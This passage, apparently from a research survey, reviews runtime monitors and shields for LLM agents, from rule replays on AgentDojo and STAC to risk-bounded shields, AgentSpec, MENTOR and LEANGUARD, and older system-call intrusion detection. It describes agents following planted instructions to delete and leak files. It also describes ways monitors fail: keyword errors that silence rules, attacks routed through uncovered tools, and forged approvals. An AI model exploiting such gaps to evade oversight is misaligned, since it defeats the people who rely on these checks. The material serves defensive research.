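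They also report a significance test on 700 harmless banking runs from many models, in which the payee rule removed 75 of the general rule's false alarms and added none. It could not have added any, because it only flags transfers that the general rule also flags. The test therefore confirms that false alarms fell, but not that the payee rule is better at telling attacks from harmless runs.

The 24.0% false-alarm rate comes from 6 of 25 runs, and all six could be among the nine that apparently used an attacker's goal as the request. The rate for ordinary banking tasks is therefore unclear. Some false alarms are unavoidable because the rule flags the first payment to any supplier that has never paid into the account. For example, one of AgentDojo's user tasks is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and the bill may name a payee that the bank has no record of.

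A similar rule for the office suite flags an email only if its recipient has not appeared in a contact list, calendar or similar record. It reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% (from seven to five of 46 runs) and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. The improvement was smaller when Kekatos and colleagues combined both refined rules with the remaining general ones, which still flagged many of the same harmless runs. In pooled runs from all four suites, false alarms fell from 29.0% to 24.2% and detection from 69.9% to 69.4%.

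Untrusted text can corrupt the history a monitor relies on. Kekatos and colleagues tested one such weakness, and accepting only answers to the agent's own lookups removed it.

### What the logs leave out

More precise rules would need the approvals and timestamps that these datasets lack. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC runs and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. They could identify a recipient or payee in 38.8% of AgentDojo runs, 58.4% of STAC runs and 5.8% of R-Judge records. The datasets also have no structured records of what each action changed and no labels for actions that cannot be undone.

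In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never replies, so they cannot approve a proposed action, and better logging alone would not supply the approvals. For comparison, the researchers examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of these runs, the user gave permission before the change. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure detection.

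STAC poses a different problem because the attacker writes the user's messages, including any approval, so a rule that accepts the user's approval would raise no alarm. Stopping such attacks requires approval from someone else or a rule about the effect of an action. In the ZIP example, that rule could forbid deleting the last copy of a document, but the monitor would have to know which copies exist.

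Kekatos and colleagues propose a log with twelve fields for each event:

| Fields | What a monitor could check with them |
|---|---|
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | who did what |
| `object`, `recipient`, `approval_id` | whether an approval covers this file or payee |
| `timestamp`, `session_id` | whether a consent is recent, and which session it belongs to |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | whether a detail came from a trusted record or an untrusted message |
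| `state_before`, `state_after` | what the action changed |

The program that runs the agent already has these details when it makes a call, so recording them should add little overhead. But the approval fields are useful only if the agent's workflow includes a step for human approval.

Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. Under a rule requiring consent within the last 24 hours, MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged one made 48 hours after. It also gave the correct verdict on all 1,400 synthetic runs that the researchers generated for seven such policies. Because they wrote both the policies and the runs, this result confirms that the time and data operators work as intended but doesn't measure how often MonPoly would detect attacks.

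### Sorting tools into types

All of these results depend on how the script classifies tools. Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tools by hand, without looking at the detection results, and the keywords gave the same main type for 47 of them. They then repeated the replay with other classifications:

| Classification | AgentDojo attacks flagged | Harmless AgentDojo runs flagged | STAC runs flagged |
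|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Hand labels where available | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keywords, ignoring tools with several types | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

The ratio of detection to false alarms falls from 2.4 to 1.8 with the hand labels, even though these should be the most accurate. They mark risky tools that the keywords missed, but harmless runs often use those tools too.

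A small mistake in the keywords can disable a rule. The first version of the list included "ack", which was meant to match tools that acknowledge something but also matched `invite_user_to_slack`. The monitor therefore treated an invitation as an approval and stopped raising alarms for the rest of the run. After the researchers fixed this and a similar error, detection in the Slack suite rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. The final list still includes "grant" as a sign of approval. In one R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog walker permanent access to a smart lock without consent, and none of the five rules raises an alarm.

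### Rules for correct procedure

In July 2026, Elkoussy and Perez used their rule language, AgentLTL, to check whether agents follow a prescribed procedure. They applied the same rules to finished runs and to calls an agent was about to make. They tested AgentLTL on twelve types of task, such as processing every item in a list or repeating a step until a total reaches a target. The tools do fixed arithmetic and have neutral names such as `tool_a`, so world knowledge gives a model no advantage.

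For each task, a program computes one correct run and derives rules from it about which tools to call, in what order, how often and with what arguments. Each rule has a weight, and a run's *compliance score* is the weight of the rules it satisfies divided by the total weight of all the rules. If the weights add up to 20 and the agent breaks one rule of weight 4, the score is 0.8. Rules about order and the number of calls make up about 73% of the total weight.

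Elkoussy and Perez ran seven language models 360 times in each of three settings. In the baseline, the rules only score the finished run. In block-and-warn, the monitor refuses a call that breaks a rule and explains why, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. In soft-block, the monitor also refuses the call, and it ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

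| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Average | 0.764 | 0.855 | 0.747 |

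Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Part of this gain is probably automatic, because the same rules block calls and score the runs. The share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Three models scored lowest under soft-block, because it ends the run before the agent can correct its mistakes.

Compliance and correctness can differ greatly. In the baseline, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94.4% of runs but satisfied only 15.3% of the checks on the full order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a much higher compliance score of 0.874 but answered correctly in only 43.3% of runs. The rules come from a single correct run, so some violations may be harmless differences in order, such as when an agent makes several independent calls at once.

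The score was more useful for training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a reward that combined compliance, correct answers and similarity to the correct run. On the full benchmark, the model's compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its share of correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%. On two types of task they had left out of training, compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 38.5 points. Because the reward also included correct answers, the compliance score may not explain all of these gains.

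They also tried a rule that every file name, identifier and number in an answer must appear in some tool result. This can reveal that an agent answered questions about a code repository from memory instead of reading the files. But an answer that contains no such details satisfies the rule automatically. When they told the models to answer only from evidence or refuse, more answers passed, but for the two larger models most of the additional passes were refusals.

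### When the agent can react

Replay can reliably show where a monitor would first intervene. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use the same monitor automaton on live calls and recorded runs. They prove that, for a safety property, the live and replay verdicts on the same run agree as long as the rule's assumptions about the environment hold.

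After the monitor refuses a call, however, the live run no longer matches the recording. The agent may ask for approval, try another tool, give up or repeat the call. In the AgentLTL results, with the same rules, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.596 to 0.867 when the monitor blocked and warned, but fell to 0.530 when the monitor could end the run. Replaying the baseline runs would give only the 0.596 figure.

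Under a shield, some agents that trigger a false alarm would obtain an approval and finish their harmless task, while others would stop, so the 29.3% false alarm rate does not measure how many harmless tasks would fail. A shield might also prevent fewer than 70.1% of the attacks, because an agent that still follows the planted instruction may pursue the attacker's goal with a tool that the rules do not cover.

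## Evidence from shields around live agents

Kekatos and colleagues leave live enforcement to future work, but other researchers have put shields around running agents and measured how much harm still occurred and how many tasks the agents finished.

### Supervisors and shields

Shields are older than language models. In 1987, Ramadge and Wonham published a theory of *supervisory control* for systems that move between discrete states, such as machines on a production line. A supervisor watches the system's events and can disable some of them, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. Because it can't prevent breakdowns, it must keep the system out of any state where a breakdown would violate the specification.

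Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied a similar idea to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the learner's chosen action if it is unsafe. Both versions need someone to supply an abstraction of the environment.

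Whether an action is safe depends on what the environment might do afterwards. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that avoids violations whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in such states. Suppose the office assistant's private folder sometimes synchronises automatically with a partner company. Saving a secret summary there breaks no rule at that moment, but the assistant cannot then prevent synchronisation from leaking it, so the shield has to block `save`.

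For an LLM agent, a shield can be a table that lists the permitted actions in each abstract state. Without the synchronised folder, the office rule gives this table:

| Has the agent read a secret file? | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| No | `read_public`, `read_secret`, `summarise`, `save`, `send`, stop |
| Yes | `read_public`, `read_secret`, `summarise`, `save`, stop |

Baheri and Wei include "stop" in every row, so the agent always has a permitted action. Stopping ends the run and hands control to a person.

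### A limit on risk from ordinary logs

Baheri and Wei published their method in October 2026. It builds such a table from logs and calculates an upper limit on the probability that an agent behind the shield does irreversible harm within a fixed number of calls. The method makes four assumptions:

1. The next abstract state depends only on the current one and the action, whatever else the transcript contains.
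2. Harm is permanent, so an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there.
3. Stopping is always possible and always safe.
4. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it.

The third assumption may not hold in ordinary work. For example, an agent that stops after deleting an old database but before loading its replacement may leave a company without either database.

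An engineer must also list the possible outcomes of each action in each state, though not their probabilities. Including an outcome that cannot occur only makes the limit looser, but leaving out a possible one makes the limit invalid.

The probabilities come from the log, with a margin for error. Suppose that an action has k possible outcomes in some state and the method uses n recorded cases. The absolute differences between the logged frequencies and the true probabilities then add up to at most

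β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2) · R/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all R state-action pairs at once. The *confidence set* for a pair contains every probability distribution over the listed outcomes that lies within this distance of the logged frequencies.

The number of cases recorded in an agent log can depend on how earlier ones turned out. For example, an assistant might repeat `save` until it works. Baheri and Wei therefore fix the number of cases, n, for each pair before they look at the log, and use exactly the first n.

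### One step of the calculation

The method works backwards from the end of the task. At each step, it assumes that the agent chooses the permitted action with the highest risk and that the true probabilities are the most dangerous ones in the confidence set.

Suppose that the office assistant has read a secret and may now `summarise`, `save` or stop. In the log, `save` had three outcomes in this state:

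| Outcome of `save` | Logged frequency | Worst case for β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| File goes to the private folder and the run ends | 90% | 85% |
| Call fails and nothing changes | 8% | 8% |
| File goes to a folder that outsiders can open | 2% | 7% |

With ten state-action pairs and 95% confidence, β = 0.1 requires about 1,420 recorded cases of this `save`. Raising one probability means lowering another by the same amount, so β = 0.1 lets the calculation move 5 percentage points from the safest outcome to the worst. With one call left, the highest possible risk of a leak is therefore 0.07.

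With two calls left, a failed `save` returns the assistant to the same state with one call left. The risk of choosing `save` is

0.85 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.07 + 0.07 × 1 = 0.0756

Summarising always leads back to the same state, with a risk of 0.07, and stopping has a risk of zero. The riskiest permitted action is `save`, so the limit on the risk for two calls is 7.56%. The same calculation with the raw frequencies gives 2.16%. A company that accepts a risk of 5% would permit `save` based on the raw frequencies, but under the cautious calculation it would have to forbid the call or collect more logs.

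If the assumptions hold, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random contents of the log, no agent behind the shield exceeds the calculated risk limit. This holds even if the agent remembers the whole transcript, chooses at random or tries to do harm. The guarantee covers every possible shield at once, so an engineer can use the same log to choose a shield and calculate its risk limit.

To choose a shield, an algorithm starts with every action permitted and forbids actions one at a time until the risk is low enough. It gives priority to actions that a competent agent rarely uses and whose removal reduces the risk a lot. It is also designed to keep the task achievable, but it may not find the least restrictive shield.

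### Actions that never appear in the log

When a pair has fewer than n recorded cases, its confidence set contains every probability distribution over the listed outcomes. If `save` never follows a secret read in the log and a leak is a listed outcome, the worst case is a leak with probability 1, so the shield forbids the call. The shield still permits an unlogged call if none of its listed outcomes can lead to harm.

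If the shield used plain frequencies instead, a log from a well-behaved agent would make the most dangerous calls look the safest, because such an agent never makes them.

Baheri and Wei demonstrated this in a simulated file system. The agent has to get confirmation, which each `read` call supplies with probability 0.5, and then modify a production file. It does harm if it changes permissions in the production directory without confirmation and then writes or deletes there, or if it deletes something elsewhere and then sends an email. The log contains 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that does neither.

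They built five shields from this log and tested each with an agent that tries to do harm:

| Shield | Calculated risk | Actual risk with a harmful agent | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts raw frequencies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
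| Uses confidence sets | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The competent agent succeeded in 99% of runs behind all five shields and never proposed a forbidden call. The comparison therefore does not show how much the extra restrictions would hinder an agent that worked differently.

The shield with confidence sets forbids about 4 of the 96 pairs. The calculated risk is so close to zero that it suggests almost none of the remaining calls can lead to harm, according to the engineers' lists. The shield's safety in this test probably comes more from those lists than from the logged frequencies, so a person could have written much the same rules directly.

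### A grid with known risks

The frequencies mattered more in two experiments on a 7 × 7 grid, where Baheri and Wei could calculate the true risk. The agent has to reach the opposite corner within 16 moves without entering the nine central cells, and each move slips with probability 0.16. Without a shield, the worst possible agent enters those cells almost every time.

The first experiment used a shield built from 12,000 logged runs and set to a maximum risk of 10%. The calculated limit on the risk was 7.2%, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. An agent that followed the most harmful permitted strategy entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. The calculated limit for this shield fell from 18.9% with 3,000 logged runs to 2.3% with 120,000.

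This caution makes the shield restrictive. It forbids 50.5% of the relevant state-action pairs, but would forbid 25.5% if the method could use the recorded cases it discards.

In the second experiment, Baheri and Wei generated 100 independent logs of 2,500 runs and another 100 of 12,000 runs, and built a shield from each log. The true risk never exceeded the calculated limit. With no failures in 100 logs, the failure rate is probably below 3%, within the promised 5%. The average true risk rose from 0.2% with the smaller logs to 0.8% with the larger ones, because shields built from more data permitted more actions.

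### Language models in the file system

In their third experiment, Baheri and Wei again used the simulated file system, this time running language models behind the shield they had built from the scripted agent's log. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at temperatures of 0 and 1. Including the scripted agent, there were seven controllers. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, the first file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

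When a model proposed a forbidden call, the shield blocked it and prompted the model again. The shield ended the run at the fourth block in a row. The table shows the five controllers for which Baheri and Wei give full results.

| Agent | Unsafe runs, no shield | Unsafe runs, shield | Successful runs, no shield | Successful runs, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
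| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the 1,050 shielded runs ended in harm. Each controller had only 150 of these runs, so its true harm rate could still be as high as 2%. At temperature 0, the 7B model did no harm unless attacked, but it followed the planted instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked runs. The shield stopped the attack by blocking the `delete` call, without changing the model's success rate.

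The 3B model usually tried to change permissions before it had confirmation. After the shield blocked the attempt, the model often got confirmation and finished the task. The 1.5B model always began with the same forbidden call and never succeeded, with or without the shield.

The experiment supports the claim that one shield can serve several language models, but only under easy conditions. The models replied with only the name of a tool, so a harmful action could not be hidden in the tool's arguments. The researchers also chose the facts, the harms and the one planted attack themselves. Larger current models could cause harm in ways that these small models from 2024 never tried.

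### Testing the chosen facts

The fourth experiment tested the first of the four assumptions, the Markov assumption. For each pair with enough data, a statistical test checked whether outcomes differed depending on the previous state. None of the 160 testable pairs on the grid or the 15 in the file system showed a significant difference. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact recording confirmation, 4 of 7 testable pairs showed a significant difference.

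The test can reveal a missing fact but cannot prove that none is missing, because it covers only pairs that appear often in the log and considers only one previous state. Considering more of the past requires much more data. When Baheri and Wei also separated the cases by previous action, no pair on the grid had enough cases left to test.

In the file system, the largest measured difference between outcome probabilities was 0.08, well within what chance could produce. But if a difference of that size were real and affected every step, it could raise the risk over ten calls by up to 10 × 0.08/2, or 40 percentage points, so even this result leaves considerable uncertainty about the risk. An engineer who changes the facts after seeing such a test needs a new log to calculate a valid limit.

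### Enforcing written rules

Most shields for LLM agents enforce rules that people write or that a language model drafts from a policy, and do not calculate the probability of harm. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), an early example, gives each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule applies before any money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Rules can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or have the language model reconsider.

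Researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it wrote programs for 422 of them. Their rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The published figure of over 90% seems to leave out two categories in which the agent's code lacked the intended flaw. Without them, the share is 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test does not measure how well the rules would catch unfamiliar risks.

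AgentSpec's rules stopped a household agent from completing any hazardous task, such as pouring water on a laptop, in any of ten categories. Without the rules, the agent completed up to 78.6% of the hazardous tasks in a category.

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, checks tool calls while the language model is still writing them. It translates rules about the order of calls into logical formulas. A *solver*, a program that looks for values that make such formulas true, then determines whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. If none can, Agent-C backtracks and has the model generate a different tool name or argument. This requires token probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models usually do not expose. When they are unavailable, Agent-C rejects the whole call and asks for another.

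On customer-service tasks for a shop, Qwen3-32B followed all the rules in 37.7% of cases without a guard, 84.1% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues translated the policy into AgentSpec's rule language themselves, so AgentSpec's own developers might have got a higher score with it. Agent-C's perfect score is expected, because its design guarantees compliance with the rules it enforces. The agent took 44% longer per task with Agent-C than without a guard.

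*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds advice about what to do next. MENTOR turns a written manual into a game between the agent and its environment, played on a finite graph. In each state, it marks the calls that would make a violation unavoidable and those that would help complete an unfinished duty. If a travel manual requires a distance check before any booking and the agent tries to book a train first, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and suggests `check_distance`.

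MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing while a required booking is missing, unless the run has reached a preset limit on calls. But one language model translates the manual into rules, and another interprets the task and some tool outputs. If either makes a mistake, the shield can work as designed and still enforce the wrong requirement.

LEANGUARD, by Sankar and colleagues, lets rules refer to the previous event, to any earlier event, or to a condition that has held since some event. Rules can track history separately for each customer or order, so reading one order does not authorise a change to another. In tests with five Qwen models, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 runs, while agents guarded by LEANGUARD made none.

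### Task success behind a shield

Blocking calls reduced task success in some tests and raised it in others:

| Shield | Agent and tasks | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | household agent, safe tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| LEANGUARD, refusal only | five Qwen models, customer service | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| LEANGUARD, refusal with explanation | five Qwen models, customer service | 72.7% | 70.9% |
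| LEANGUARD, no permission to write | five Qwen models, DTap | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Agent-C | GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| MENTOR | Gemma 4, shop | 16% | 40% |

The figures measure different things. Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent finishes it without breaking a rule, so some of the improvement with Agent-C may come from tasks that the unguarded agent could already finish by breaking one. Anand and colleagues are stricter still and count a task only if all five attempts succeed.

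A shield can also raise ordinary task success when a violation would spoil the result. On airline tasks, an agent that wrongly cancels a ticket fails because it leaves the database in the wrong final state. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that short programs that check arguments and the database can prevent such failures. *NOMOS* had a similar effect on airline tasks and made repeated attempts more consistent. The rate at which all five attempts succeeded rose from 51% of the single-attempt rate without *NOMOS* to 67% with it.

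The same kind of shield can block legitimate work that looks like an attack. NOMOS reduced harmless task completion by up to 76 percentage points in parts of AgentDojo. On DTap, a benchmark of prompt injections, LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But Sankar and colleagues gave the agent no write access, so it also failed most harmless tasks. Its success rate on DTap's harmless telecom tasks, which need no write access, did not change.

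Rules that a language model writes for each task can be wrong in other ways. *Sapien* (2026) has a model write a policy, divided into stages, before the agent starts. The policy often stopped the agent from finishing the task because the model had not seen the real data or had left out a tool that the agent needed for reading. In one task, however, the stages kept the agent on course, when without them it had run out of turns.

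### After a block

The simplest response to a forbidden call is to end the run. This prevents further harm but also gives up tasks that the agent could still have finished. The 3B model in the file system would have lost its gain in success, because it needed a second attempt after the refusal. With ProbGuard, agents completed many more tasks under warnings than under its strictest halting.

If the shield lets the agent try again, the wording of the refusal can affect whether the agent succeeds. When LEANGUARD's refusals named the violated rule and gave a hint, the agent later completed 48 blocked actions correctly, compared with 34 after a bare refusal. These explanations also raised task success for four of the five models, but the largest model's success fell from 75.9% to 71.2%.

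Anand and colleagues report that agents behind other guards often keep repeating a blocked call. On shop tasks with Gemma 4, MENTOR reached 40%, while none of the three other guards they tested exceeded 21%. They gave AgentSpec rules from their own translation process, so better rules alone are unlikely to explain the difference. However, besides giving advice, MENTOR also prevents early stopping and interprets text with a language model.

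Kamath and colleagues compared two retry methods on Qwen3-8B. On shop tasks, the success rate was 42.1% with backtracking within a call and 36.5% with rejecting the whole call and asking again. Backtracking also used fewer tokens.

Some agents often fail to recover after a shield rejects an action. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had a language model check each action that two small agents proposed on customer-service tasks. In one setting, the checker rejected 94% of the forbidden actions, but at most 5.3% of runs in any setting succeeded without a violation. The systems with a planner and a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

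The agents rarely succeeded even without a rejection, although Sah and colleagues emphasise how rarely they succeeded after one. Runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, and runs with rejections but no tool errors 18.7%. Allowing more attempts would probably not have helped much, since just 28 runs reached the limit of three rejections in a row, and only one of them succeeded. At that limit, the system accepted the agent's last proposal, so it was not a strict shield.

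Blocking can be followed by a new attack. Ray ran a 7-billion-parameter agent on AgentDojo tasks with language models as gates. Over 949 runs, a strict gate cut attack success from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls and reduced task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more permissive gate blocked 12% of calls and left task success at 24.3%, but did not clearly reduce attacks.

Ray then compared 389 tasks with and without each gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only in the unguarded run and 5 only in the guarded one. With the permissive gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. If the agent samples its outputs, some of these differences in outcome would also occur between two unguarded runs.

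Asking a person to confirm an action allows legitimate actions to continue, provided that the agent cannot forge the answer. LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to the exact call and the current state of the database, and accepts it only once, so a planted message that says the customer has already agreed has no effect. These studies provide little evidence about how well people would make such decisions, because AgentSpec's developers inspected the flagged programs themselves and a language model played the customer in the customer-service tests.

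## Evidence on change and evasion, from system-call monitoring to agents

Monitors for LLM agents are too new to have a long record of handling updates and attacks. The closest precedent is in operating systems, where researchers have modelled the normal behaviour of programs since the 1990s. A program must ask the operating system to open a file, send data over a network or start another program, and each such request is a *system call*. A log of system calls therefore resembles an agent's log of tool calls, and a monitor in the operating system can stop a call before it takes effect.

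### A table of normal calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, represented normal behaviour as a table. For each system call, the table lists the calls that have followed it at each distance from one to k steps. To check a new run, the monitor counts its pairs of calls that are missing from the table.

With k = 2, runs A and B of the office assistant put six entries in the table. The leak contains three pairs. One is missing from the table because `send` never came two steps after `read_secret` in either run, so the leak's mismatch rate is 1/3. The table does not record pairs of calls more than k steps apart, so it cannot express a rule about the whole run, whereas the fact "secret read" can.

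Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a mail program that ran with full administrator rights. A set of 112 test messages, which covered as many normal uses as possible, produced over 1.5 million system calls. With k = 5, the table had about 1,500 entries. Unix had about 180 system calls, so 162,000 entries (180 × 180 × 5) were possible, and sendmail used less than 1% of them. In a sample of 10,000 calls, almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000.

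Other programs differed greatly from sendmail, with mismatch rates of 4.8% to 32.1%. Attacks were harder to distinguish from normal behaviour. Forrest and colleagues recorded seven successful break-ins, six through sendmail and one through a printing program, with rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. Three had lower mismatch rates than a fault with no attacker, in which two accounts kept forwarding mail to each other (1.8%). A threshold high enough to ignore this fault would have missed those three attacks.

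Harmless mail had a mismatch rate of zero only because the researchers had added every mismatch they found to the table. They set no alarm threshold and did not measure false alarms on a mail server in everyday use.

The method can detect a break-in only if the break-in produces unusual system calls. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss an intruder who logs in with another user's password, because that intruder can use programs in the ordinary way. An agent that follows a planted instruction using its usual tools poses a similar problem.

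### Models derived from source code

A table learned from examples raises a false alarm when a program does something legitimate that the examples did not include. Sekar, Bendre and colleagues (2001) reduced this problem in *A Fast Automaton-Based Method for Detecting Anomalous Program Behaviors*. They learned a finite-state machine whose state is the place in the program's code that made the latest call, so two calls of the same type from different places lead to different states. If the training runs go through a loop once, the machine accepts any number of passes. For typical programs, the machine takes up a few kilobytes, and the work per call is constant. It still raises false alarms about parts of the program that the training runs never reached.

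Wagner and Dean (2001), in *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis*, built their model from a program's source code instead of training runs. Their software works out the orders in which the program could make its system calls. An unmodified program cannot depart from this model, so it causes no false alarms. If an attacker injects code that makes a call the model does not allow at that point, the monitor detects it. When developers release a new version of the program, they can repeat the analysis without collecting new logs.

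The model may still accept sequences that the program could never produce. Suppose two parts of a program use the same function to read a file, one before printing it and the other before emailing it. A finite-state model that tracks only the current place in the code would accept a run that enters the function from the printing part and returns to the emailing part. To exclude this, the model needs a *stack*, a list of the places unfinished functions must return to. Wagner and Dean built such a model, but it was too slow for some of the programs they tested. They also built a faster one that records only which calls can directly follow each other, much like the last-activity machine.

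Later work made monitoring with a stack faster. *Formalizing Sensitivity in Static Analysis for Intrusion Detection* (2004) attributes the slowness to ambiguity about what is on the stack, and removes the ambiguity by giving the monitor more information about the running program. In *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection* (2004), Giffin and colleagues checked changes to the stack at function calls as well as system calls. Their model was about ten times as precise as a finite-state machine without a stack, and it ran in similar time when they used a technique that limits the extra checks.

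| Model | Built from | What its state records | False alarms on an unmodified program | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrest and colleagues | recorded runs | the last few calls | possible | low |
| Sekar and colleagues | recorded runs | place in the code | possible | low |
| Wagner and Dean, pairs of calls | source code | the last call | none | low |
| Wagner and Dean, with a stack | source code | place in the code and unfinished functions | none | high |
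| Giffin and colleagues | program code | place in the code and unfinished functions | none | similar to a finite-state machine |

Researchers in this field often measure a model's precision by the average number of different calls it would accept next, where lower is better. A model that scores well on this measure can still accept a harmful run. Over the six steps of runs A and B, the last-activity machine accepts an average of 1.7 activities per step, and the fact-based machine accepts 3.3. The last-activity machine is about twice as precise by this measure, but it accepts the leak and the fact-based machine does not.

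Ben-Cohen and Wool (2008) note that learned models raise false alarms that repeatedly require a user to step in, and that writing models by hand is tedious. Their Linux monitor, *Korset*, derives the model from the program's code instead.

### Why an agent has no equivalent source code

The source code of the program that runs an LLM agent mostly passes on whatever tool call the language model generates. An analysis like Wagner and Dean's would therefore produce a model in which any tool can follow any other. This model would raise no false alarms, but it would also accept the leak and every other sequence of available tools. The analysis could recover only what the programmers fixed in advance, such as the stages of a hard-coded workflow or the fact that a result follows each call.

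An agent's choice of tool depends on its language model's weights and the text in its prompt. The weights contain no written branches for an analyser to follow, and the text includes files, web pages and messages that nobody has seen yet. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small differences in tool outputs can lead an agent to act differently even when its model generates text without randomness. Reading the agent's code and prompt therefore cannot show which sequences of tool calls it will produce.

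Forrest and colleagues chose programs with administrator rights partly because their behaviour is limited in range and fairly stable over time. A general-purpose agent has a much wider range of behaviour, but the order in which it uses tools may still be fairly regular. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the order of tool names from the arguments and hypothesises that the order is far more consistent than the arguments when an agent repeats a task. If so, a sequence model would raise fewer false alarms than a model of whole calls, but it would ignore the arguments, which vary most.

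A written policy can only partly replace source code, because it describes what an agent should do, while source code determines what a program can do. An agent that no one has tampered with can therefore still break the policy, and a badly written policy can forbid legitimate work.

### When legitimate behaviour changes

Each table Forrest and colleagues built was specific to a software version, a configuration and local habits of use. They rebuilt sendmail's table for each operating system and configuration they tried, and did not allow for normal behaviour to change over time. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) later described the aim as detecting security violations without too many false alarms about routine changes.

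A learned model of an agent can become almost useless when the agent's tools and tasks change. Cho and colleagues replayed runs from one dataset on machines built from another and got fitness values between 0.00 and 0.51. Fitness separated the two datasets perfectly in every pair, which they present as success in recognising unfamiliar data. But a company that gives its agent a new job would see the same low fitness without any attack. Changing only the language model had a much smaller effect in their customer-service data, where one machine could replay four models' runs.

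A single new tool can cause many false alarms. Suppose an office assistant gets a `translate` tool and uses it in 5% of its 10,000 monthly runs. A monitor that flags unknown transitions would flag those 500 runs every month until someone updated its model. Replacing a tool can also make a written rule incomplete without warning. For example, a rule that mentions only `send` would miss a secret file sent with a new `share_link` tool.

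Providers can also change a language model without changing its name, by pointing the name at an updated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several measurements of such drift. In one, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

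A model's behaviour may change even when its name includes a date. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-4o in which a measure of influence between two kinds of preference averaged 1.176 over eight repetitions in May 2026. In June, with the same protocol and the same dated model name, it was zero in all eight. The paper concludes that an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation. However, a fault could also produce exact zeros in every repetition, for example if the analysis program no longer recognised the format of the answers. The experiment therefore shows that a result can stop holding within weeks, but the cause is less clear.

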